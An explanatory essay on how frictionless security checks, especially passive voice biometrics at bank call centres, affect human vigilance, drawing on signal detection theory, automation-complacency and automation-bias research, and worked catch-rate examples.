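# Removing friction from security checks and what it costs human vigilance

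## What is removed when a security check becomes invisible

Security checks establish whether a person, a message or an action is what it appears to be. People used to perform these checks themselves. A guard looked at a pass, a clerk compared signatures, and a bank employee asked a caller questions that only the customer should be able to answer. Software now does much of this work in the background, filtering email, scoring card payments and recognising voices, often without requiring anything from the people involved. Designers call such checks "frictionless". Friction is the time or effort a check requires from the person who performs it or passes through it, or the interruption it causes them. People who no longer check anything may also stop noticing what the software misses.

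When a customer phones a bank to send money to a new account, the call-centre agent in the older method starts by asking for personal details. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives social security number, date of birth and mother's maiden name as examples. The agent compares the answers with the customer's record and decides whether to go on. In the newer method, the agent starts by asking what the caller needs. While the caller explains, software compares their speech with a stored voiceprint, a mathematical description of the customer's voice, and shows the result on the agent's screen.

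The newer procedure is a form of invisible verification, a check that runs automatically and requires no action from the person being checked. Staff may or may not see the result.

### How a passive voice check works

The industry calls this method passive voice biometrics because it works on ordinary talk. An active system needs a set phrase, such as "My Voice is my Password", which customers of the Irish bank AIB say when they call, according to AIB's *What is Voice ID?*. Saying the phrase takes a few seconds, and the customer is almost certain to notice the check.

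Before software can recognise a caller's voice, the caller must enrol, and enrolment relies on the old identity check. Amazon sold a passive product called Voice ID until it ended support on May 20, 2026. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* describes how the agent first confirmed a new caller's identity by existing means, such as a maiden name or a one-time code sent by text message. The software then collected 30 seconds of speech, excluding silences, and calculated a voiceprint that reflected rhythm, pitch, intonation and loudness. *Voice Biometrics for Live Agents*, from the contact-centre company NiCE, describes a similar sequence with an explicit consent step. The agent enters a customer number, sees that no voiceprint exists, asks the standard questions and then offers enrolment. If the caller agrees, the agent keeps them talking for 20 to 40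 seconds, perhaps by asking why they called. An impostor who passed the questions could enrol their own voice under the customer's name, and later checks would then work in the impostor's favour.

On later calls, the software measures how closely the caller's speech resembles only the voiceprint of the customer they claim to be. Voice ID needed ten seconds of speech by default, while NiCE gives a range of half a second to three seconds. Some products also compare the caller with a list of known fraudsters' voices. The two comparisons are separate, so Voice ID could mark the same caller as both authenticated and a high fraud risk, according to AWS's *Flow block in Connect Customer*.

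The comparison produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the software accepts a caller. Voice ID's default was 90. Hiya's *Verification thresholds*, a guide for software developers, explains that a higher threshold lets in fewer impostors but turns away more genuine callers. Under the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, a biometric system must accept no more than one impostor in 10,000 and should reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. The first figure applies only to "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to imitate anyone. The guidelines also rule out voice comparison, but they are written for federal agencies' online services and do not bind banks.

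What the agent sees varies from product to product. AWS's *Enroll callers in Voice ID in the Contact Control Panel (CCP)* shows that Voice ID displayed "Authenticated", "Not authenticated" or "Inconclusive" (usually a sign of too little speech), alongside the fraud risk. Agents needed a permission in AWS's system to see these results. NiCE's *Voice Authentication in Agent* describes a finer scale, on which a match or a mismatch comes with high, medium or low confidence. Talkdesk's *Troubleshooting Voice Biometric Failures* describes a product that reduces a score between 0% and 100% to "Successful" or "Failed". These details probably matter, because "match, low confidence" gives an agent a reason to ask one more question and "Successful" does not.

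Real banks mix the procedures in the two phone calls above. A failed voice match need not end the call, and NiCE leaves the next step to each company's rules. At the US bank Chase, staff may go back to security questions if the line is noisy or the request calls for more verification, according to its *Security as unique as your voice*. The investment firm Fidelity uses other methods whenever it cannot verify a customer by voice. Banner Bank's *Voice Verification* describes staff asking questions until a customer's voiceprint is complete, which can take three calls, and continuing to ask them of anyone who declines to enrol. Wells Fargo told KQED, a public broadcaster in California, that a voiceprint alone never gives access to an account.

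Adoption of voice biometrics has been uneven. Amazon and Google have both left the business, and CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* attributes the technology's limited uptake in call centres partly to cost and privacy law. Despite that headline, Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) has since announced a new voice check for September 15, 2026, that can verify callers before they reach an employee. Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous fraud detection to live calls, according to McConvey (2026) in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*.

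### What counts as friction

Researchers in usable security often define friction more narrowly. *The Framework of Security-Enhancing Friction* (Distler, Lenzini and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a momentary disturbance that does no lasting harm to the user's experience or trust. This definition suits the paper's aim of recommending some friction. The paper compares friction to a speed bump, and one example it gives is a prompt that makes a user retype a suspicious web address before visiting it. It draws on earlier work by Cox and colleagues, who argued that a small obstacle can interrupt a mindless action long enough for the person to reflect on it.

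This definition leaves out cases where friction does harm. Hielscher, Schöps and colleagues, in *Lacking the Tools and Support to Fix Friction*, interviewed 14 experienced security managers, who recognised that friction often lowers productivity and makes their organisations more vulnerable. Employees get round measures that keep them from doing their jobs. Hielscher, Friedauer and colleagues, in *Case Study*, surveyed 182 employees of a German car-parts supplier and list lost concentration, frustration and stress among the harms of friction. Treating friction simply as a burden leaves open whether it also improves security.

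Friction in a security check may not make people more vigilant. Vigilance is the readiness to notice and act on something wrong, and it should be measured by what people catch, not by how alert they say they are. An agent can read out the same three questions two hundred times a week and listen only for whether the answers are right. Removing the questions for that agent saves time and loses little.

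### Three changes under one name

"Removing friction" runs together three changes that could affect people quite differently.

One change is that the agent no longer does the checking. Asking for a date of birth tests whether the caller knows it, but it also lets the agent hear a long pause or a second voice prompting the caller. With passive biometrics, the agent instead supervises a process that usually works. Studies of people who monitor reliable automation test this change most directly.

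Fewer threats also reach the agent, at least among the calls that the software has passed. This could matter even if the agent still asked every question, since someone who almost never meets an impostor may stop expecting one. Experiments at simulated checkpoints can isolate this effect because the participants do all the searching themselves and the researchers vary only how often a threat appears.

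Another difference is whether the agent is given a verdict or told nothing. An agent who sees a verdict can rely on it or overrule it, while one who is told nothing has no sign that a check took place, let alone of the software's level of confidence. Experiments that show people an automatic verdict, sometimes a wrong one, test the first case. Field records of browser warnings and login prompts address a related question, how people treat a signal that keeps coming back. Phishing emails that get through a filter are closer to the second case, but the threats have also become rarer there, and the two effects are hard to separate.

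The remaining kinds of evidence either do not separate these changes or do not test them. An incident at a call centre can show that software and staff failed together, but not which change caused the failure. Interviews and surveys record what people believe about their protection, which may influence what they catch, but do not measure what they catch. Studies of people who approve the actions of AI agents (software that carries out tasks, for example by running commands on a computer) leave the person in charge of the check. They mostly test what happens when nearly every request is harmless and, where a classifier judges the request first, how its verdict affects the person's judgement.

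### A thousand calls

A hypothetical example illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 calls, ten of them from impostors. The software flags eight of the impostors and 50 of the 990 genuine customers, a rate close to the 5% ceiling in the NIST guidelines.

| | All calls | Calls the software passes | Calls the software flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Genuine customers | 990 | 940 | 50 |
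| Total | 1,000 | 942 | 58 |
| Prevalence of impostors | 1% | 0.2% | 14% |

The catch rate is the share of real threats that a person or system detects. Here, the software's catch rate is 80%. A false alarm is a harmless case treated as a threat, and there are 50 here. Prevalence is the share of real threats among the cases that reach a checker.

The software splits calls into two groups with very different shares of impostors. An agent who takes 50 calls a day used to speak to an impostor every second day, on average. Among the calls the software passes, the same agent now meets one about every ten working days. About one flagged caller in seven is an impostor, so the agent has much more reason to suspect a flagged call than any call before the software. But the other six are false alarms, and an agent could easily come to read a flag as a sign of a bad phone line.

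### Staff and customers

An agent's vigilance protects against callers who pretend to be customers, while a customer's vigilance protects largely against callers who pretend to be the bank. ABA Banking Journal (2026), the American Bankers Association's magazine, describes attackers who use synthetic audio to pose as banks, payment processors or the police and extract account details from customers or employees. A voice check on the bank's phone line does not protect customers from fraudulent calls they receive at home.

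It is not clear whether an invisible check makes customers easier to fool. People who never have to tell the bank their mother's maiden name might find it odd when a stranger asks for it, and hang up. Or they might assume the bank's software will prevent any fraud, and be less careful.

Customers can also become unaware that a check is happening. *A look at how your voice is being used to ID you* (2014) summarises an Associated Press investigation that found Chase and Wells Fargo quietly taking some callers' voiceprints to fight fraud. Chase now describes its system openly and tells customers that they don't need to do anything. Such checks lack what NIST calls "authentication intent", which a process establishes by requiring the person to respond explicitly to each request. This makes it harder for someone else to use their credentials without their knowledge. NIST gives the example of a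 phone camera, which might capture a face for another purpose, so the capture alone cannot show that the owner meant to log in. Ordinary talk on a bank's phone line seems to present the same problem.

There is a good argument that security should not depend on customer vigilance. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. A cryptographic key tied to the genuine website protects distracted and attentive users equally well against a fake login page. Voice comparison is much weaker, because its result is a probability and a voice is not a secret.

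### The question

When a check becomes invisible, does the human catch rate fall on the cases people still see, and by how much? The answer does not determine whether the whole system of software, staff and customers is safer or less safe than before.

Suppose the agents at the invented bank used to stop six of the ten impostors by asking questions. They now stop neither of the two whom the software passes, so their catch rate on those calls has dropped from 60% to zero. The bank is still safer than it was if it turns away all eight impostors the software flags. But if a failed match only sends the caller back to the old questions, and the agents are as good at those as before, they stop about five of the eight. The bank is then worse off than before it bought the software, because an impostor can get in either by passing the software's check or by answering the questions.

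Even if this second bank's agents kept questioning every caller and catching 60% of impostors, the total would only climb back to six. The simple formula for combining the two catch rates assumes that a flag stops the caller. When it doesn't, any gain has to come from what the agent does differently after seeing the flag.

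## What theories of attention and risk predict

When software checks first and people check what it lets through, two numbers determine how much fraud they stop together. Let *a* be the share that the automatic check stops, and *h* the share of the remainder that people catch. The combined catch rate is

a + (1 − a)h

Theories of attention and risk are mostly about *h*: whether it falls once the automatic check is in place, how far, and why.

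### What a fall in vigilance costs

Suppose a payments team working without software catches 60 of every 100 frauds. The firm then buys software that catches 90. The staff now see very little fraud and catch only one of the remaining ten, for a total of 91. If they had stayed as good as they were, they would have caught six, for a total of 96. Their decline lets through five more frauds in every 100, but the firm still catches far more than the 60 it caught before.

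Attackers then adapt by making better voice clones or learning which payments the software ignores, and the check now catches only 30 of the 100 frauds. Staff still catch 10% of the 70 that reach them, so the firm catches 37 in total, fewer than it would have caught without the software.

The firm breaks even when a + (1 − a) × 0.10 = 0.60, which gives 0.90a = 0.50, or a ≈ 56%. If the staff's catch rate had fallen only to 30%, the firm would break even at 43%. The loss from the staff's decline alone is (1 − a) times the drop in their catch rate. For a drop from 60% to 10%, that is 5 frauds in 100 when the check catches 90, and 35 when it catches 30. A firm could therefore easily overlook the decline while its software works well.

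The example assumes the staff don't recover. Seventy frauds in a hundred would probably attract attention once customers complained, so 37 is best read as the result for the weeks or months before the staff adjust.

A low *h* may also reflect harder cases rather than less vigilance, because people now see only the cases the software missed. If the ten frauds that pass the check are all among the 40 that the staff never caught, *h* is zero even though nobody has become less vigilant. To show a loss of vigilance, a study has to compare how people do on the same kind of case with and without the automatic check.

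### Rare threats and the ideal observer

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Signal detection theory predicts this effect even for a checker who never gets tired or bored. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s, partly to describe how operators read radar screens.

The theory assumes that a single number *x* can represent how suspicious each case seems to the checker. For harmless cases, *x* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For threats, the curve has the same shape but is centered at d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The distance between the two means, d′, measures sensitivity, or how well the checker can tell threats from harmless cases. Because the curves overlap, no rule separates threats from harmless cases perfectly. The checker picks a criterion *c* and raises the alarm whenever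 *x* exceeds it.

An ideal observer sets *c* where raising the alarm and staying silent have the same expected cost. If *p* is the prevalence, and f₁ and f₀ are the heights of the threat curve and the harmless curve, that happens when

p × f₁(c) × cost of a miss = (1 − p) × f₀(c) × cost of a false alarm

For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio f₁(c)/f₀(c) equals exp(d′c − d′²/2). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

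c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

The catch rate is the share of the threat curve above *c*, or Φ(d′ − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d′ = 2 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the criterion simplifies to c = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)/p].

| Prevalence | Harmless cases per threat | Criterion *c* | Catch rate | Share of harmless cases that raise an alarm |
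|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The observer's sensitivity is the same in every row, and only the criterion changes. In 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence, an observer who kept the criterion at 1.00 would catch 84 of the 100 threats and raise about 1,570 false alarms. The ideal observer, who uses a higher criterion, catches ten threats and raises about five false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the ideal observer's result is much better.

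In security, a miss and a false alarm are rarely equally bad. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the catch rate at 1% prevalence rises from 10% to 44%. If it is as bad as 99, this offsets the 99 harmless cases for every threat. The criterion then returns to 1.00 and the catch rate to 84%, but 16% of harmless cases raise an alarm. With sensitivity fixed, an organisation can raise its catch rate only by accepting more false alarms.

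A checker's criterion for raising an alarm depends on how errors affect the checker. When a manager tracks call length, a call-centre agent who raises a false alarm immediately faces a longer call and an annoyed customer, but may never hear about a fraud that got through. The agent could therefore require much stronger evidence of fraud before raising an alarm than the bank would choose.

The theory gives a definite forecast for the invented bank, where ten of 1,000 calls came from impostors and agents stopped six of them by asking questions. If the agents' d′ is 2, a 60% catch rate at 1% prevalence means they treat a miss as about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. If both values stay the same when the software is added, the agents' catch rate falls to about 30% among the calls it passes, where prevalence is 0.2%, and rises to about 95% among the calls it flags, where prevalence is 14%. If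 a flag only sends the caller back to the agent, the bank stops about eight impostors instead of six and turns away about 23 genuine customers instead of 40.

So the bank can be safer even if agents catch impostors half as often on calls the software has passed. This forecast holds only if agents see the flag and take it seriously, and if their own impressions are independent of the software's. An impostor with a good voice clone may fool both the agent and the software.

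In the forecast, rarity alone lowers the agents' catch rate on passed calls from 60% to 30%. If real agents' catch rate falls to 5%, they have probably lost sensitivity as well, and changing incentives would only partly restore it. Experiments with rare targets can distinguish a shifted criterion from lost sensitivity because researchers count false alarms as well as misses.

### Handing over the check

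In signal detection theory, the checker's job stays the same and only the frequency of threats changes. Removing friction usually changes the job too. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how automation changes the work of industrial plant operators. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

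Taking over from an automated system becomes harder because the operator no longer practises. Bainbridge observes that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge less well when they seldom need it. Operators who ran a plant manually also had a current picture of what it was doing, and some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. An operator suddenly called in by an alarm has no such picture, and needs to be more skilled than usual because something is probably already wrong with the plant.

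A call centre has the same problem in a milder form. Agents who ask security questions only after a failed voice match ask them mostly on bad lines and with doubtful callers. An agent who has asked them for years knows how a genuine customer sounds while trying to remember an old address, but one hired after the software arrived may not. Bainbridge reported a similar concern that automated plants relied on the skills of monitors who had once been manual operators, and that the next generation would lack those skills. If this is right, *h* could hold up for years and then fall as experienced staff leave, and a trial of a few months would miss the effect.

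Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This limit applies to a guard watching a bank of screens, but less obviously to an agent who talks to people all day.

A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the system is doing the job correctly. An agent can't hear that a voice score of 91 should have been 70. At most, the agent can notice something the software doesn't measure, such as a customer who seems to be reading from a script.

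She suggests practice on a simulator or a short spell of manual control in each shift. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

### Complacency as a problem of attention

Operators who keep their skills may still fail to check an automatic system. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed several decades of experiments, many of them in simulated cockpits, and proposed one explanation for two failures that researchers had mostly studied separately. Automation complacency means checking an automatic system less often or less closely than the task requires because it usually works. Automation bias means following the system's verdict, or relying on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the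 contrary.

Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's limited attention. How readily the person withdraws attention from the automated task depends on the system's reliability, the workload and the person's own trust in automation. Because the system is usually right, looking away usually has no bad consequences, and the person learns to look even less. Noticing a failure tends to make the person look more. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

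These theories also allow for a subtler failure, in which people look at the contradicting evidence and still follow the machine because they focus on its verdict and barely process the rest. An agent could see "low confidence" on the screen, hear an odd pause on the line and carry on because the software reported a match.

Monitoring can decline without laziness. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation in which simple linked units learn from experience. The simulation reproduces both the decline in monitoring and the improvement when the system occasionally hands control back to the operator. This shows that ordinary learning is enough to produce the pattern, though it doesn't prove that people work this way.

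The attentional account predicts that invisible verification will reduce vigilance most where staff are busy with something else while the software checks. Call-centre agents normally work this way, because they are carrying out the customer's request during the check. The account also predicts a larger reduction where nobody tells staff about frauds that got through, since failures they never hear about cannot restore their attention.

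### Repeated signals

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. It is much more general than complacency and occurs even in animals with very simple nervous systems. Thompson and Spencer (1966) listed its standard features. The response recovers if the signal stops for a while, and can return after a different or stronger stimulus. The weakening also spreads to similar signals.

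Browser certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm a website's identity, are a likely example of habituation. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, reported that practically all the certificate errors users saw were false alarms, and cited research by Sunshine and colleagues suggesting that repeated harmless warnings train people to ignore them. An ideal observer would also ignore such warnings but would change behaviour as soon as the stakes changed, whereas a habituated person may dismiss the one important warning because it looks like the others.

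Habituation is therefore a reason to remove some friction. If a firm drops prompts that almost never matter, people should respond more strongly to those that remain. Keeping a task also does not guarantee that people will pay attention to it. Bainbridge notes that plant managers made operators keep a written log so that they would watch the instruments, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

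But a new system can introduce new repeated signals. If the invented bank's agents see every result, they soon stop reading the reassuring messages and, since most flags are false alarms, learn to distrust the warnings.

### Risk compensation and risk homeostasis

Risk compensation concerns how much care people choose to take, whereas the theories so far concern what they notice. People who feel better protected may take less care. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea prominent in 1975 with a study of American car-safety rules, in which he argued that drivers had offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

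Gerald Wilde, a psychologist, proposed the stronger version, risk homeostasis, in 1982. He assumed that each person has a target level of risk, compares it with the risk they perceive, and adjusts their behaviour until the two match. Under this theory, only a change in the target would bring a lasting reduction in accidents per person, so a safety device that left the target unchanged would not. Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, compared the theory with accident records in 1986 and rejected it.

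For the payments team, complete compensation would keep the total at 60 frauds caught. That requires h = (0.60 − a)/(1 − a). If the check catches 30% (a = 0.30), the human catch rate, h, has to fall to 43%. If it catches half, h has to fall to 20%. Once the check catches more than 60%, losses stay below their old level even if staff catch nothing.

Full risk homeostasis would then require someone to take more risk elsewhere. A bank might, for example, raise its limit on telephone transfers because it trusts the voice check. The effect of that choice would appear in the bank's losses but not in the staff's catch rate.

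Unlike the other theories, compensation also depends on how protected people feel. A customer who doesn't know about a voice check won't feel more protected by it, so the same software should make customers less careful at a bank that advertises it than at one that runs it quietly. The low-prevalence effect could still occur at either bank, because staff at both meet fewer impostors.

Customers may have little risk to compensate for. Herley pointed out that American banks absorbed almost all losses from unauthorised transfers, and that a federal rule capped a customer's liability at $50 if they reported the loss within two days. Customers who are tricked into making a transfer themselves can lose much more. Risk homeostasis, the theory that people hold their risk constant, needs to be tested against evidence, and some surveys have tested it among computer users.

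### When paying less attention is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure is poor evidence of complacency. Someone monitoring several things can look at each only some of the time, and will miss some failures that occur between looks even with a perfect schedule. To show that people are complacent, a researcher must work out how often an ideal monitor would look and then show that they looked less often. For a system that almost never fails, the ideal rate may be very low, so reduced attention is not necessarily a fault.

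Few studies make that calculation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes it for a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so in that simulation higher reliability did not justify monitoring the automation less. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

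At the invented bank, an agent might reasonably question callers less once the software is in place. Suppose that questioning a caller exposes 60% of impostors. Without the software, the agent catches one impostor for about every 170 callers questioned. Among the calls that the software passes, the agent has to question nearly 800 callers to catch one. Each round of questions takes as much time and irritates customers as much as before, but is only about a fifth as likely to catch an impostor.

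Herley applied the same reasoning to ordinary computer users. Security advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than the harm from an attack multiplied by how much the advice reduces the chance of that harm. For an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes up ten hours of each victim's time, even advice that prevented it completely would waste time overall if it took each user more than about one second a day. He put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, which equaled 2.6 minutes' pay at the minimum wage then in force. The figures are old, and higher losses would justify proportionally more effort, but the method still applies.

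In *More is Not the Answer* (2016), Herley concluded that designers should ask for users' attention only as a last resort. One of his examples is the demand for passwords strong enough to survive an attack on a stolen password file. Millions of people make that effort in case a service fails to protect one file, when the service could protect the file instead.

Attention given to one check may also be unavailable for another. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the costs and benefits to themselves and have a limited budget of effort for security. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the same research, adds that perceived cost matters more than measurable cost and that the load adds up across tasks.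 Herley says that past a certain point, further demands lead people to look for ways round the rules. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, had already argued that insecure behaviour often results more from how organisations implement security mechanisms, and from users' lack of knowledge, than from carelessness.

The compliance budget predicts that removing a burdensome check will make people more willing to comply with the others. This is plausible, but compliance is different from vigilance, since an employee may willingly follow every remaining rule and still fail to notice a strange request. People may also spend the time they save on their jobs rather than on security.

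One weak point in the argument from reasonable inattention is that the person who saves the effort often does not bear the loss. An agent who skips a question saves 20 seconds, while the bank or a customer loses the money. Herley's case is strongest for unpaid users who would both make the effort and bear the losses from fraud, and weaker for employees whom a bank pays to check.

Attackers respond to what people do. A worn valve does not fail more often because its operator has stopped looking at it, but a fraudster who discovers that agents never question a caller the software has passed will concentrate on passing the software. A low rate of checking that was right for last year's failure rate can therefore become too low as attackers adapt and failures increase.

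Edwards, Poole and Stoll (2007), in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?*, raised a different objection, about what users know. When a security tool can't reach a decision, it can prompt the user for one or proceed without one. If it prompts them, the user has never had to think about the matter, because the tool normally hides it. For example, a firewall might prompt them to decide whether a named program may contact a numeric IP address. The better the automation normally works, the less prepared the user is for the exception. If the tool proceeds, the user may have no sign that anything went wrong. A spam filter that permanently deletes messages also gives them no chance to correct a mistake.

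Despite their paper's title, Edwards and colleagues accept imperfect automation where its benefits exceed the risk of failure. They recommend that designers show users some of how the automation works during normal use, so that exceptions surprise them less, and phrase any decision in terms of what the user is trying to do. For the firewall, that could mean a message inside the music program saying that it is connecting to an unfamiliar shop.

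Herley would presumably ask how much attention it takes to show users more of how a security system works, since every extra indicator competes for the little they have. Edwards and colleagues offer design principles and examples, but do not measure whether people who see more of the system's workings catch more of its mistakes.

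## Studies of people who monitor reliable automation

Since the early 1990s, aviation psychologists have measured how well people notice the mistakes of a system that usually works. Participants do some of a pilot's tasks in a simulator while an automatic aid does the rest. The researchers occasionally make the aid fail and count how many failures participants catch.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first such evidence in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a PC-based flight simulation. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

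For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than those with a changing one. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so participants may have been responding to predictability as well as to quality. A voice check that performs the same way every day is closer to the constant condition.

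When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They did worse when they also had other work to do, as call-centre agents do. They could evidently see the failures, and boredom is a weak explanation for missing them, since monitoring alone is presumably duller than monitoring while flying.

An automated routine that fails several times in a session is much less reliable than any system a bank would buy. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) instead tested a routine that failed only once, and found that people were more likely to miss the failure late in a session than early on.

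### The same events with and without an aid

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that tested people on the same events with and without automation. Her team had 80 students do three tasks in a flight simulation: keep a moving circle centred with a joystick, press a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and press another when a gauge entered its red zone.

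Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The eight trials, each just over eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
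|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, out of the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People caught 97% of the six unannounced events without the aid and 59% with it. Rarity cannot explain the difference, because both groups faced the same events equally often. The experiment therefore comes close to isolating the effect of handing a check to automation.

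The aid still helped overall. Students who used it gained about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. If they had kept relying on it to the same degree, it would have stopped helping once it got about one event in five wrong.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who said it let them off-load responsibility made more errors, both by missing unannounced events and by following bad instructions. So a call-centre agent could rate the voice software as mediocre and still leave identity checks to it.

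Students with the aid steered no better in the joystick task than students without it, and they reported the same effort. This fits poorly with the idea that people shift attention from an automated task to their other work.

The errors on wrong instructions are harder to excuse, because students only had to look at the gauge or the map on the same screen to see that an instruction was wrong. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

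### Pilots and the engine that was not on fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits rather than undergraduates with ten minutes of practice. The flights included events that the automation failed to report and others that it reported wrongly.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The aircraft's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. During preparation, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

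These pilots knew the right procedure and could state it. Bank staff could likewise do very well on a quiz about fraud procedures and still let the next impostor through.

When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots how they had reached their decisions, the pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that had not been there. This is a problem for anyone who investigates a fraud by interviewing the employee involved, because an agent who says the caller's answers sounded right may sincerely remember a check that never happened.

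### Prompts, training and a second person

If people stop checking because it takes effort, a designer could put some of the effort back. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. Working through a paper list adds friction, which may have led the pilots to look at their instruments again.

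Skitka's second experiment tested a smaller amount of friction. Her team gave the same kind of aid to 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. For half the crews, every instruction from the aid came with the word "Verify", which had no measurable effect on either kind of error. Telling students during training that they must verify instructions did not help significantly either.

Adding a second crew member made no difference, although both were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilots also had to solve arithmetic problems, so they were not free to watch the screen. Their situation seems a fair model of a supervisor who is nominally watching several agents.

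The only training that helped covered people's tendency to rely too much on automated aids and the two kinds of error that result. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's figures are compatible with that if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the best-trained group obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions. But cutting those errors by a third would still be worth something to a bank. Unannounced events are a harder problem because nothing cues a trained person to look, whereas an instruction at least gives them something to doubt.

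### When automation takes over more of the task

Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Eighteen experiments, mostly with students, compared smaller and larger degrees of such automation. More automation generally meant better performance when it worked (average rank correlation 0.51) and worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated.

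The damage seemed greatest once automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Among the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The correlation is strong but the evidence is thin, because only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. The pooled analysis also used only the rank order of conditions, so it doesn't show how many more errors people make.

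A voice check that shows the agent a confidence level supplies an analysis and leaves the decision to the agent, while one that skips the security questions whenever the score is high enough makes the decision itself. The pooled results give some reason to prefer the first design, at least for days when the software is down.

A breakdown, though, is easier to deal with than a silent failure, because the person knows to take over when the automation stops. When the software accepts an impostor, nothing stops, and the agent has to notice that something is wrong before any skill at questioning can help. This may be why the number of simultaneous tasks made no visible difference in the pooled results but a large one in the work of Parasuraman and colleagues, whose participants had to detect the failures.

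Newer work has made it harder to say who will struggle to take over from automation. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) tried to repeat earlier findings by Griffiths and colleagues. In the earlier work, people using a higher degree of automation took over more slowly when they trusted it more than usual. The new study found no effect of trust, but people who were more engaged in the task took over faster, and those with a higher workload were less accurate.

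Trust also recovers quickly. In a driving experiment, *How Can I Trust You* (2025), participants trusted the automation less after it failed, but their trust was rising again within ten seconds of the end of a second failure. If people monitor automation less closely as they trust it more, one fraud will not keep call centre staff alert for long. That assumption is quite doubtful, however, because trust predicted so little in the other study.

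Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when automation was on, but that results across the literature are mixed.

### Lapses of attention and loss of skill

People can miss things while automation is running because they have stopped looking or because they no longer know what to look for. Those who have only stopped looking can start again as soon as they have a reason to, while the others need practice first. Switching the automation off and seeing how well people do alone can distinguish the two problems.

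The flight simulations mostly show lapses rather than loss of skill. Participants learned the task that day and used the automation for only an hour or two, so their skills had little time to decay. Evidence for loss of skill has to come from people who have worked with automation for much longer.

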